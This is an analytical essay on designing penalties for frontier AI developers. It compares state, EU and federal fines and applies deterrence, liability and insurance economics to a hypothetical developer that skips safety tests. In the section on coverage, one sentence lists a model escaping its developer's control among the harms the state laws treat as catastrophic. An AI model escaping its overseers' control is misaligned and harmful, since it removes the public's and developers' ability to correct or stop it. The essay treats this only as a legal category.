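# Designing penalties for frontier AI developers that cannot simply be priced in

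## Frontier developers and the penalties the law now provides

A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. These models can write software, answer questions on most subjects and carry out long tasks with little supervision. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, California passed a law on frontier AI in 2025, and New York and Illinois have since passed their own. Each law gives these companies duties and sets a penalty, usually a sum of money, for failing to meet them.

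A company *prices in* a penalty when it expects to gain more from breaking the law than the penalty will cost. The penalty then fails to deter it, and the company treats it as a business expense, much as a delivery company budgets for parking tickets. Suppose a developer can gain $50 million by skipping some safety tests and releasing a model a month early. If it is certain to be fined $1 million, it still comes out $49 million ahead, and if it might escape the fine, its expected gain is larger still. Judging whether developers could price in the new penalties requires knowing the legal maximums and the companies' accounts.

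### Who the laws cover, and what counts as a breach

The American laws classify developers by the computing power used to train their models and by annual revenue. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), usually known as SB 53, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A "large" frontier developer has trained such a model and has annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act uses the same thresholds, according to Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, also uses them.

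The main federal proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), keeps the computing threshold but measures a developer's size by both revenue and AI spending over three years. A developer that has spent $1 billion on development needs only $50 million in revenue to count as large. This would cover laboratories that spend heavily before they have much to sell, which the state laws' revenue test can miss.

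Under all these laws, a large developer's central duty is to publish and follow a safety framework, a document on how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes published frameworks as an emerging consensus among state and international rules. The state laws set a high threshold for "catastrophic". A single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in property damage, and the model must have contributed in a particular way, such as by giving expert help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

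A developer commits a breach if it fails to publish the framework or ignores it. It also commits a breach if it makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, unless it did so in good faith and on reasonable grounds. Developers must also report critical safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. Under the Illinois text, the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) counts as an incident only if it leads to death or bodily injury. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report any theft of weights.

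The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model, and the EU AI Act lets the European Commission require a model's withdrawal. Defying such an order would be a breach of either act. The state laws give no official a comparable power, though New York's attorney general can ask a court for an injunction.

SB 315 sets no penalty for the harm itself. If a developer fully follows its framework and its model then contributes to a hundred deaths, the deaths alone do not put the company in breach of the Act. The victims' families would have to sue under ordinary liability law, which SB 315 does not change.

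### Fines, damages and orders

Suppose a developer promises certain tests in its framework, skips them, and releases a model that helps a criminal wreck a hospital chain's computer systems. The state's attorney general can sue for a *fine*, which American statutes call a civil penalty. The company owes the state this money for breaking a rule, whether or not the breach hurt anybody. The hospitals can sue for *damages*, which compensate them for their losses and so grow with the harm. If the company knew of the danger and went ahead regardless, an American court may also award them *punitive damages*, which are meant to punish the company. A *non-monetary sanction* is any penalty other than a payment, such as an order to withdraw the model, the loss of a licence, exclusion from government contracts or, for an individual, prison.

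A company can budget for a fine, because legislators fix the ceiling in advance. Damages are harder to predict, but victims have to prove their case, and legislators disagree about how hard that should be. A bill before the Illinois General Assembly, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), would shield developers from liability for critical harms they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, if they had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. In Congress, a House Democrat has proposed draft legislation that would make it easier to sue developers, as Law360 reported in *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

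*Limited liability* also restricts how much victims can collect in damages. A company is a legal person separate from its owners, and its debts are its own. If a court orders a developer with $30 billion in assets to pay victims $100 billion, the developer pays what it can and goes bankrupt, leaving $70 billion unpaid. The shareholders lose the value of their shares but owe nothing more. This limit is irrelevant to a $1 million fine, which any large frontier developer can pay, but it matters a great deal in a catastrophe, when damages could exceed the developer's assets.

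### The maximum penalties

California's penalties depend on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million each. An analysis for the California Legislature lists the breaches covered. The bill's author had proposed a cap of $10 million, but amendments cut it to $1 million, according to another legislative analysis.

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have tied the penalty to the cost of the computing power used to train the model. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* gives the maximums as 10% of that cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For a training run with a $1 billion computing bill, the maximums would have been $100 million and $300 million. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reports that the legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024 and the governor vetoed it.

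New York kept California's $1 million cap for a first violation and raised it to $3 million for each later one. Illinois copied that structure, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out, and added a duty to hire an independent auditor every year. Its governor signed the law on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

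Under Article 101 of the EU AI Act, the Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026).

Bills in Congress usually count violations by the day. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925; Restrepo, 2026, *The FRONTIER Act Explained*) would treat each day of a continuing breach as a separate violation. So would the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, a bill from Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner that would create an AI Safety Board to set enforceable standards.

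Two other Senate bills set minimum fines. Warner's Secure A.I. Development Act would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to a model before release, and King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* describes the fine for refusing. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 bill, would forbid deployment by any developer that did not take part in a federal evaluation programme. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* gives the penalty under that bill.

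| Law or bill | Breach | Penalty | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Missing documents, false statements, unreported incidents, ignoring one's own framework | Up to $1 million per violation | In force since 1 January 2026 | California Legislature; Gluck |
| New York RAISE Act | Violations of the Act's main duties | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation | Signed December 2025; takes effect 1 January 2027 | Gluck |
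| Illinois SB 315 | As in California, plus failing to have an audit | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation | Signed July 2026; takes effect 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Illinois General Assembly |
| New York and Illinois | Operating without a current disclosure statement | $1,000 a day | As above | Gluck; Illinois General Assembly |
| EU AI Act | Breach of the duties for general-purpose models, refusing information or access, defying a Commission measure | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 | Article 101 of the Act |
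| FRONTIER Act | Breach of transparency, reporting or verification duties | Up to $1 million per violation per day | Pending; introduced July 2026 | U.S. House of Representatives |
| FRONTIER Act | Defying an emergency order | Up to $10 million per violation per day | As above | U.S. House of Representatives |
| Schatz-Warner bill | Non-compliance with the bill's requirements | Up to $250,000 per violation per day | Introduced 24 September 2026; no committee vote scheduled by 8 October | Mills |
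| Secure A.I. Development Act (S. 5061) | Refusing the National Security Agency access | At least $100,000 a day | Introduced 2026 | King & Spalding |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Refusing to take part in evaluation, or deploying regardless | At least $1 million a day | Introduced 2025 | Biometric Update |

The penalties in the federal rows may never take effect. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then lapses, though a sponsor can reintroduce it. Gold (2026), in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*, reported on another proposal, a bipartisan transparency bill that the Federal Trade Commission would enforce. Senate negotiators have also drafted a bill with a duty of care and a power to block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

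That Senate draft, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from enforcing laws that impose new transparency, auditing and incident reporting obligations on developers, which is most of what the three state laws do. If passed, it would mostly replace the state penalties with larger federal ones. State attorneys general who opted in could sue to collect them.

The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire a licensed verifier, give it access and respond to its reports, with the daily fine for each failure. The Act's list of punishable breaches does not include leaving a risk above the acceptable level. Without an emergency order, a developer that submitted every document on time but made few of the recommended changes might owe nothing, unless it had also broken its own framework.

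### What the sums mean to a developer

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Fortune's November 2026 article *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. That is about $185 million a day. The maximum penalty for a first violation, $1 million in all three states, equals about eight minutes of revenue, and the $3 million for a repeat violation equals about 23 minutes.

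A fixed fine also becomes a smaller share of revenue when a company grows this fast. When California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, Anthropic was taking in $1 million in revenue about every hour and a half. Biometric Update judged a fine of $1 million a day "high enough to bite even the sector's largest companies". Such a fine would have taken nearly 7% of Anthropic's daily revenue in the third quarter of 2025, but about 0.5% a year later.

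The EU's percentage keeps pace better, but it lags because it applies to the preceding year's turnover. The maximum would be $168 million after four quarters like the third quarter of 2025 and about $2 billion after four like the third quarter of 2026.

Even the FRONTIER Act's fine of $10 million a day is only about 5% of Anthropic's daily revenue. If an emergency order covered everything the company sold, the company could defy it, pay a single fine each day and keep most of the revenue. The fine would exceed the revenue at stake only if the order covered a model earning less than $10 million a day. A prosecutor might find several violations in one day, which would raise the total, and the bill also provides for court injunctions and a possible prison term for wilful defiance.

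A developer would not necessarily price in every fine in the table, because that depends on the gain from the particular breach. Publishing a transparency report costs a company little, since the laws accept the model documentation that developers already release, and a $1 million fine may be ample to secure compliance. Following a safety framework can cost much more if it means holding back a product. Anthropic's revenue is about $1.3 billion a week, so a release that raised sales by 1% would bring in an extra $13 million in its first week.

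Revenue is also a crude measure of how much a fine burdens a company. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the same quarter, so a penalty set as a share of its operating profit would have been zero. Its net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge on convertible notes (loans that can turn into shares), so the net loss is a poor guide to the company's ability to pay.

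Companies pay fines from cash, and neither losses nor revenue growth shows how much they have. Investors may have just supplied plenty of cash to a company that is losing money, while a company with soaring revenue can run short. Anthropic's filing disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. A $1 million fine is negligible beside those commitments, but a $2 billion fine due at once would compete for cash with the bills for chips and data centres.

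Market value measures what the owners stand to lose. Anthropic announced a funding round in February 2026 that valued it at $380 billion. The growth rates in Fortune's report imply that its revenue that quarter was only about $4.7 billion, so the valuation is badly out of date. Even at that valuation, a $2 billion fine is about half of one per cent. The valuation reflects profits that investors expect years from now, and those later profits may also be where a breach brings the largest gain. A developer that skips tests to stay ahead of its rivals may win customers for years, which would hardly show in one quarter's revenue. An order that took its best model off the market would reduce those expected profits, and could cost shareholders far more than the fines in the table.

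## The arithmetic of a fine

The standard model of when a penalty deters comes from a 1968 article by the economist Gary Becker, later reprinted in a collection as *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974). Becker assumed that people commit an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from the best lawful use of the same time and resources. Offenders in the model have ordinary motives and differ from other people only in their costs and benefits.

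### When a breach pays

Becker wrote the expected utility of an offence as p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y). Here Y is the income from the offence, p is the probability of conviction, f is the punishment in money terms, and U converts money into utility. For a company that is risk neutral, meaning that it cares only about the average outcome, the expression shrinks to Y − p × f. Writing g for the gain, the company breaches if

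g > p × f

and the fine at which it would be indifferent, the break-even fine, is g / p.

A hypothetical frontier developer has $70 billion in yearly revenue, $40 billion in cash and a total value of $400 billion. The revenue is close to what Anthropic would take in over four quarters like the third quarter of 2026, and the other figures are assumptions. The law requires a 60-day safety test before each release. Skipping the test is worth $8 billion, mainly because customers who adopt a model early tend to stay. The chance of a sanction is 25%, so the break-even fine is $8 billion / 0.25, or $32 billion, which is 46% of yearly revenue.

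The fines now in law or before Congress are far below this. A $1 million fine has an expected cost of $250,000. A fine of 3% of turnover, the EU's maximum, would be $2.1 billion, with an expected cost of $525 million. Even if the FRONTIER Act's top rate of $10 million a day applied here and detection were certain, 60 days of fines would cost only $600 million. In all three cases the developer would still have a net gain of more than $7 billion.

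At $1 million per violation, prosecutors would need to prove 32,000 violations to reach the break-even fine. A fine of $10 million for each day the untested model stayed on sale would take 800 days to reach $8 billion, again assuming certain detection.

The break-even fine is very sensitive to the probability of a sanction:

| Probability of a sanction | Break-even fine | Share of yearly revenue | Share of cash | Share of total value |
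|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $8 billion | 11% | 20% | 2% |
| 50% | $16 billion | 23% | 40% | 4% |
| 25% | $32 billion | 46% | 80% | 8% |
| 10% | $80 billion | 114% | 200% | 20% |
| 5% | $160 billion | 229% | 400% | 40% |

At 2% the break-even fine equals the value of the whole company, and below that no fine would be enough.

Two features of Becker's model could bring these numbers down. First, f covers every loss that conviction causes the offender, whoever imposes it. If a developer convicted of skipping its tests would also lose $10 billion from departing customers, the fine itself need only be $22 billion. Second, companies may not be risk neutral. A one-in-four chance of losing 80% of the company's cash could worry a cautious board more than a certain loss of $8 billion, in which case a smaller fine would deter it. A board that likes risk would need a larger one. Becker showed that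 raising the probability of punishment deters such offenders more than raising its size by the same percentage. Early studies of seven serious crimes, including burglary and robbery, usually found that pattern, but they are weak evidence about boards of directors.

### Harm, gain and the multiplier

The break-even fine depends on the developer's gain, but economists who study enforcement more often start from the harm. In their survey of the field, *law, public enforcement of*, Polinsky and Shavell (2008) give the optimal fine as h / p, where h is the harm and p is the probability of detection, which is held fixed. The expected fine then equals the harm, so a company goes ahead only if it gains more than others lose. Jeremy Bentham stated the essence of this formula in 1789.

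Dividing by p is the same as multiplying by 1/p, which is called the multiplier. *Punitive Damages* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1998) uses this idea to argue that American courts should ordinarily award punitive damages if, and only if, the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. If a developer has a 25% chance of being held liable, the multiplier is four, so for a $100 million loss it would pay $100 million in compensation and $300 million in punitive damages. If it caused four such losses and was held liable for only one, its payment would still equal the $400 million total loss.

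On this view, the multiplier should be close to one for a breach that everybody can see, such as a missing public document, and much higher for one that a company can hide. How wicked the conduct was and how wealthy the defendant is matter much less, although American courts emphasise both. Calandrillo (2012) similarly supported punitive damages where a defendant had previously escaped liability, even if the conduct was not egregious, and objected to enormous awards made simply because the conduct was offensive. The same reasoning counts against setting a fine purely by turnover, which is at best a rough guide to how much a company gains from a breach or how much damage the breach does.

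Whether a fine of h / p would deter the hypothetical developer depends on the risk it creates. Suppose that skipping the test adds a 1% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected harm is $10 billion, and the fine of $40 billion is enough to deter. If the added chance is only 0.1%, the expected harm is $1 billion, the fine is $4 billion, and the developer skips the test and pays the fine. Under the theory, that is the right result because a gain of $8 billion outweighs a harm of $1 billion, but only if the $8 billion is a gain to society as well as to the developer. If most of it comes from customers taken from rivals, the rivals' losses cancel most of the gain, and a fine based on safety risk alone is too low.

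A lawmaker could avoid estimating harm by taking away the gain instead. Polinsky and Shavell (1993) argued in *Should Liability Be Based on the Harm to the Victim* that even a slight underestimate of the gain can make this approach fail. In their example, an act brings a gain of $1,000 and the court puts the gain at $950. The injurer keeps $50 and so commits the act, whether the harm is $2,000 or $200,000. A court that based liability on harm could greatly underestimate a $200,000 harm and still set liability far above the $1,000 gain.

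They illustrated the difference with a million imaginary people whose gains and harms were each spread evenly between $1 and $100. When the court could misjudge both quantities by up to $1, gain-based liability reduced total welfare to 32% below its maximum, and harm-based liability reduced it by less than 1%. When the possible error about harm rose to $25 and the possible error about gain stayed at $1, the reductions were 35% and 4%. Errors about harm did little damage because they changed people's decisions only when gain and harm were nearly equal.

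If a court put the hypothetical developer's gain at $6 billion and multiplied by four, it would impose a $24 billion fine, and the developer would still expect to profit by $2 billion. American law has a partial remedy. The racketeering statute, for instance, allows a fine of up to twice the gross profits. Doubling the court's figure would give $48 billion, which is well above the break-even fine despite the error, but also more cash than the developer has.

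The preference for harm-based liability may not fully carry over to frontier AI. In the 1993 paper, when injurers can foresee the court's mistakes, harm-based liability is certain to be better only if the errors about harm are small enough. A court can add up the cost of an oil spill, but it has no comparable way to find out whether skipping a test added a 1% or a 0.01% chance of catastrophe. For the hypothetical developer, that is the difference between a $40 billion fine and a $400 million one. The developer's gain does leave evidence, in sales forecasts, internal messages about release dates and later revenue. American environmental law already sets some penalties at no less than the economic value of a delay in complying, which is close to the gain from skipping a test. A fine based on gain, with a generous margin for error, therefore looks more workable for a skipped test than one based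 on harm.

### Prices and sanctions

A fine of h / p lets the developer decide whether to commit the violation, while a fine safely above g / p is meant to deter it from doing so. The legal scholar Robert Cooter drew this distinction in a 1984 article, *Prices and Sanctions*. According to a summary in the Cato Institute's *Planning Their Way to Poverty*, Cooter defined a price as money charged for doing what is permitted, and a sanction as a penalty for doing what is forbidden. A city that charges drivers to enter its centre is setting a price, and wants some of them to pay it. Suspending drunk drivers' licences is a sanction, because the city wants nobody to drive drunk, even if they would accept the penalty.

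A price rises smoothly with the amount of the activity, while a sanction jumps as soon as someone crosses a line. Cooter argued that because the jump is usually more than enough to deter, few people are close to undecided about crossing the line, so moderate changes in the size of the sanction have little effect. They respond much more to where the line is. People who face a price weigh it against the benefits, and many will change their behaviour when it goes up or down.

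The penalties in the state AI laws are sanctions in form, since they punish forbidden conduct. But a $1 million penalty is too small to work as a sanction against a gain of $8 billion, and the developer can treat it as a low price. Daily fines also resemble prices, since a company can buy one day of non-compliance, or 60, at a known rate.

In Cooter's account, the choice between a price and a sanction depends on what officials know. They should set a price when they can measure the harm in each case but do not know how much of the activity is best, and impose a sanction when they know what conduct is best but cannot measure the harm. Skipping a catastrophic-risk test fits the second case. Experts may disagree widely about the expected harm, but legislators can still decide that no developer should release a model of a certain power without the test. That decision could be mistaken, but a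 fine meant to enforce it has to exceed the break-even amount.

A price suits harms that are frequent, modest and easy to value. If a developer's coding model sometimes damages customers' files, a regulator has little idea how much extra checking would be worth the expense, but a court can value the lost files. Making the developer pay for each loss lets it work out the right amount of checking. It also gives the developer a reason to consider how widely it sells the model. Polinsky and Shavell point out in their survey that companies that escape liability by meeting a safety standard tend to do too much of the activity, because they pay nothing for the harm that remains. A company that pays the price and carries on is doing what lawmakers intended. New York and Illinois charge $1,000 a day for operating without a current disclosure statement. Provided that a few days' lateness does little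 damage, it matters little if developers treat that charge as a price.

### Caps, detection and delay

A cap on fines prevents the law from deterring violations whose gains exceed a certain size. It also rules out the cheapest form of enforcement in Becker's model, which is to save on investigators by catching fewer offenders and fining each of them more. This works in the model because a risk-neutral offender responds only to the expected fine, p × f. Once the fine reaches its legal maximum, the state can increase deterrence only by catching more offenders, which takes auditors, technical staff and access to the company's records.

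Detection is likely to vary with the breach. Anyone can notice that a developer has not published a safety framework, so the probability of a sanction is high and the fine only has to exceed the cost of complying. For an early version of New York's bill, Rinehart (2025), in *Why New York’s New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, asked leading language models to estimate that cost, and they put it at 1,070 to 2,810 hours of work in the first year. At an assumed $200 an hour this comes to between about $200,000 and $560,000. That is a crude way to estimate a cost, but both figures are well below the $1 million maximum. A test that the company reported as complete but cut short is much harder to discover from outside. (A later section, "The record of fines in antitrust, environmental and bank enforcement", gives measured detection rates from other industries.)

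The probability of a fine may also be lowest for the companies with the most to gain. Frazier (2025), in *Regulatory Misalignment and the RAISE Act*, argued that a short-staffed attorney general's office might pursue the smallest laboratories first, because the large ones have top lawyers and cases against them are less certain to succeed. That would be a reasonable use of a small budget, but it would leave the largest developers with the weakest deterrent.

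Delay weakens a fine further, because the developer collects its gain at once and pays years later, after investigation, trial and appeal. If the developer discounts future costs at 15% a year and expects to pay in five years, each dollar of the fine costs it about 50 cents in present value, and the break-even fine doubles to about $64 billion. Courts could cancel this effect by adding interest at the developer's own discount rate. Basing the fine on a percentage of turnover would also offset some of the delay, if the law uses turnover from a recent year and the developer has grown since the violation.

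Uncapped damages can still fail to deter if the harm is large enough. In the earlier example, the developer's skipped test adds a 1% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. Even if a court were certain to hold the developer liable afterwards, its owners could lose no more than the company's $400 billion value, so their expected loss is $4 billion, half of what they gain by skipping the test. This inability to pay, which the next section covers, gives a legislator reason to penalise the skipped test itself, before any harm occurs. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of a chemical company that could be penalised either for using a substandard tank or for the spill when the tank ruptures. The penalty for the tank can be much smaller because it has to match only the expected harm, so the company is more likely to be able to pay it. In the AI example, a $40 billion fine for skipping the test would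 deter the developer, even though a $1 trillion claim after the catastrophe would not.

### Racing against a rival

So far the $8 billion has been fixed, but in a race it depends on what rivals do. Suppose two equally capable developers compete for a market worth $16 billion in profit, and the first to release a model takes all of it. A developer that runs the 60-day test while its rival skips it always loses. If both run the test, or both skip it, each has an even chance of winning.

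If both run the test, each can expect $8 billion. If only one skips it, that developer gets $16 billion and the other gets nothing. Skipping therefore gains a developer $8 billion whatever its rival does, and the break-even fine is again $32 billion. If the only penalty is the 3% fine, both developers skip the test and each expects $7.475 billion, slightly less than if both had complied. The public gets a model 60 days sooner but faces the risk that comes with skipping the test.

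A fine above $32 billion would lead both developers to run the test, and neither would have to pay it. Both would be better off than under the weaker fine, so a developer that dislikes regulation in general might still want this penalty to be large. Alex Bores, who wrote New York's bill, described it in similar terms, and Rinehart quotes him as saying it would ensure "that no company has an economic incentive to cut corners".

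The result depends heavily on assuming that the winner takes the whole market. If the first developer to release took 60% of the market and the second 40%, skipping the test would be worth $1.6 billion and the break-even fine would fall to $6.4 billion, still about three times the EU maximum for this company. Real markets for AI models have several sellers, and customers can switch, which supports the lower figure. Investors who expect one company to pull permanently ahead would choose the higher figure, or one above it.

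Suppose next that one developer is ahead, with a 90% chance of winning if both run the test or both skip it. If the leader expects its rival to run the test, skipping it raises the leader's chance of winning from 90% to 100%. That gain is worth $1.6 billion, and a fine of $6.4 billion would deter the leader from skipping. If the leader expects its rival to skip the test, it is certain to lose if it runs the test, so skipping is worth $14.4 billion and the break-even fine is about $58 billion. The difference between the two fines comes entirely from the leader's belief about its rival. This suggests that evidence of rivals' compliance, such as published audit results, could partly substitute for a very large fine.

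The developer that is behind, by contrast, is most tempted to break the rule when the leader complies, because that is then its only good chance of winning. It probably also has less money to pay a fine.

Widespread breaches can also overwhelm enforcers. If an attorney general's office can handle only one case at a time, two simultaneous breaches halve each company's chance of being sanctioned and double the break-even fine. Enforcers may be unable to penalize developers abroad at all. Frazier warned that badly designed state rules could push developers into other jurisdictions or lead users to rely on foreign models. A domestic fine can stop a domestic company from skipping the test, but it does not change what that company expects a foreign rival to do.

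### The case against very large fines

A $32 billion fine would also affect companies that obey the law, because courts make mistakes. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a court will wrongly find that a compliant developer skipped its test. With a $1 million fine, that risk costs the developer an average of $10,000 per release. With a $32 billion fine, it costs $320 million, and the developer would drop any model it expected to earn less than that. It might also spend heavily on precautions that serve only to persuade a judge that it complied.

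Court errors also weaken deterrence. The Polinsky and Shavell survey covers two kinds: clearing the guilty, which lowers the expected fine for breaking the law, and punishing the innocent, which raises the expected fine for obeying it. If these errors occur with probabilities a and c once a case has begun, the condition for a breach becomes g > (1 − a − c) × p × f. In the hypothetical, suppose the chance of a court case is 25% whether or not the developer has complied, and each error occurs 10% of the time. The break-even fine then rises from $32 billion to $40 billion. Inaccurate courts therefore need larger fines, which make each wrongful verdict more damaging.

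How serious this is depends on the duty. Frazier objected that the June 2025 version of New York's bill relied on vague standards, such as "reasonable protections", that judges without technical training would have to interpret. A fine of tens of billions for misjudging what is reasonable would be hard to defend. The risk of error is much lower when the question is whether a company ran a specified test for 60 days, which a court can mostly settle using the company's computer logs. The largest fines belong with such duties, and spending money to make verdicts more accurate would both protect compliant companies and strengthen deterrence.

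Opponents of large fines also worry that developers would abandon useful work. A heavy fine for skipping a test does not by itself penalise building or selling models, because the developer can avoid it by running the test. The developer then loses the value of 60 days, which may be too high a cost if the test detects little. A large fine makes a pointless rule more costly because companies will actually follow it, so legislators who raise the penalty need to be more confident in the test.

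A fixed sum would also fall unevenly. Frazier argued that a $10 million fine, the maximum for a first violation in the version he reviewed, could be a business cost for a large laboratory and an "existential event" for a smaller one. His point about smaller laboratories is less persuasive for the law New York eventually passed, which covers developers with revenue above $500 million. For them, $10 million is less than 2% of a year's revenue. A flat fine of $32 billion would bankrupt most of them. A fine based on each company's gain would often avoid that, because a smaller company usually has less to gain from an early release, although a developer trailing in a race is an exception.

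The remaining objection is that a fixed fine gives a company already in breach no further reason to avoid a worse offence. Suppose the law imposes $40 billion for any departure from the required test, and an engineer ruins the first day's results by accident. The developer already faces an expected fine of $10 billion. Skipping the other 59 days of testing adds nothing to that fine and brings in most of the $8 billion. Economists call the missing incentive *marginal deterrence*, and creating it requires a heavier penalty for a worse offence than for a lesser one. The Polinsky and Shavell survey, which cites Stigler's *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (Stigler, 1974) among the sources of the idea, gives the example of a kidnapper deciding whether to kill the victim.

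A fine charged by the day may not deter short violations, because the first days skipped may be worth far more than the last, particularly in a race. At $600 million for each missing day, the full 60 days would cost $36 billion, which is above the break-even fine. But if skipping ten days is worth $4 billion, the $6 billion fine for it has an expected cost of only $1.5 billion, and the developer will skip ten days. Legislators could instead set the fine at $20 billion for ten days, rising to $40 billion for 60. Each step would then cost the developer more than it gained, and the largest fine would take all its cash.

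Even that schedule would fail if the probability of a sanction were 10% instead of 25%. Deterring the ten-day breach would take a $40 billion fine, so the developer would have no more cash to lose by skipping all 60 days. Legislators would have to choose between deterring the small breach and giving the developer a reason not to turn it into a large one. If auditors searched hardest for tests that a company had skipped entirely, and this raised the chance of a sanction for skipping them above 20%, the same $40 billion fine would deter both breaches.

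## Firms that cannot pay, and the people inside them

Economists call a company *judgment-proof* if it could not pay the full amount a court might award against it. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) set out the standard model of how such a company behaves.

### The judgment-proof model

An injurer in the model has assets y and might cause an accident with harm h. It can spend x on care, and more care lowers the probability of an accident, p(x). The best level of care for society minimises the total of care and expected harm:

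x + p(x) × h

If y is less than h, the injurer cannot lose more than y, so it minimises

x + p(x) × y

and takes only as much care as it would if the harm were y. Shavell gave the example of an electric utility with assets of $100 million that is considering a nuclear plant which could cause billions in losses. The utility may spend too little on safety, and it may also build a plant that is not worth its risks.

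Suppose that a developer is worth $400 billion, that its models carry a 1% chance each year of causing $2 trillion in harm, and that a precaution costing $5 billion a year would cut the chance to 0.2%. The precaution would save society 0.8% of $2 trillion, or $16 billion a year in expectation. It would save the owners only 0.8% of $400 billion, or $3.2 billion, so the developer skips it. The company would have to be worth $625 billion for the precaution to pay for itself for the owners.

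That calculation assumes *strict liability*, under which the developer pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Under a *negligence* rule, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. If courts regard the $5 billion precaution as reasonable care, taking it frees the developer from all liability, so the precaution is worth the full 1% of $400 billion, or $4 billion. That is still less than it costs, but a company worth $500 billion would now take it. Shavell showed more generally that negligence gives poorly funded injurers a stronger incentive to take care than strict liability does, provided courts can tell what proper care is.

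### What a developer has to lose

Most of the $400 billion is profit that investors expect in later years. If y included only the developer's $40 billion in cash, the precaution would be worth $320 million to it. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, objects that the simple model ignores future profits and the non-financial losses a founder might suffer in a bankruptcy. $400 billion is therefore the better value of y for predicting how the owners will behave.

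A developer's valuation is a poor guide to what victims could collect. After a disaster, customers might leave and a government might order the model withdrawn. Trout points out that the assets of AI start-ups are mostly intangible or consist of their staff's skills, which creditors cannot easily sell. Staff can also leave for a competitor, since California does not enforce non-compete agreements.

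Suppose a disaster would destroy $300 billion of the company's $400 billion value even if nobody sued. Liability could then add at most $100 billion to the owners' loss, which would still be capped at $400 billion. A fall in the share price before any disaster also weakens the owners' incentive to take precautions. If a market slump cut the company's value to $100 billion, the precaution would be worth only $800 million to them, although the danger to everyone else would be the same.

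Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, asked whether developers could pay a $20 billion judgment, roughly the most that commercial insurers might cover for one company. On mid-2025 figures, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could, several start-ups could not, and OpenAI and Anthropic might have had to raise the money. He concluded that racing and overconfidence were bigger problems for the industry than inability to pay, and doubted that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash. His argument is persuasive for a $20 billion harm, and more so now that the largest start-ups are worth several times as much. It is less persuasive for a $2 trillion harm, which is five times the hypothetical developer's value.

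### Finding somebody who can pay

A government could allow only companies with enough assets into the business. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, found that the best minimum is always below the possible harm, because a higher one excludes companies whose work is worth more than its expected harm. A minimum of $2 trillion would exclude almost every AI developer in the world. A minimum of $625 billion would be enough to make this precaution worthwhile, but it would still exclude the hypothetical developer. A requirement based on market value could also fail just when victims needed the money.

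Compulsory insurance could in principle give a smaller company the right incentive. A fair premium for $2 trillion of cover would be $20 billion a year without the precaution and $4 billion with it, so the company would spend $5 billion on the precaution to save $16 billion in premiums. It would not buy this cover voluntarily, because four-fifths of the premium would pay for losses that its owners would never bear.

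The result holds only if the insurer can observe the precaution and adjust the premium. Otherwise, a fully insured developer pays the same premium whether or not it takes care, so it has no financial reason to do so. Shavell found that compulsory insurance can then be worse than an asset requirement. An insurer could more easily check whether a developer had installed a security system than whether its engineers took a worrying test result seriously.

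Insurers' capacity is a more immediate limit. Trout puts the total surplus of American property and casualty insurers at about $1.1 trillion, which has to cover every risk they insure. If the developer had to buy $20 billion of cover on top of its own assets, the precaution would save it only $160 million in premiums. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) applies the traditional tests of an insurable risk to AI. One test is that the maximum loss is bounded, which a catastrophe of this size would hardly meet. Insurers are already wary of smaller AI claims, and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) cites several reports of insurers withdrawing cover or excluding AI from their policies.

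Trout argues for compulsory insurance mainly because insurers can inspect a company, demand safety standards and fund research that no single developer would pay for alone. The compensation they pay is a secondary reason. But he also found insurers in other industries that underpriced risks to win business and encouraged customers to comply superficially or hide information. He recommends a specialised insurer, preferably a mutual owned by its policyholders, to cover a few large developers for catastrophes. He would forbid a developer from meeting the requirement through an insurer that it owned itself.

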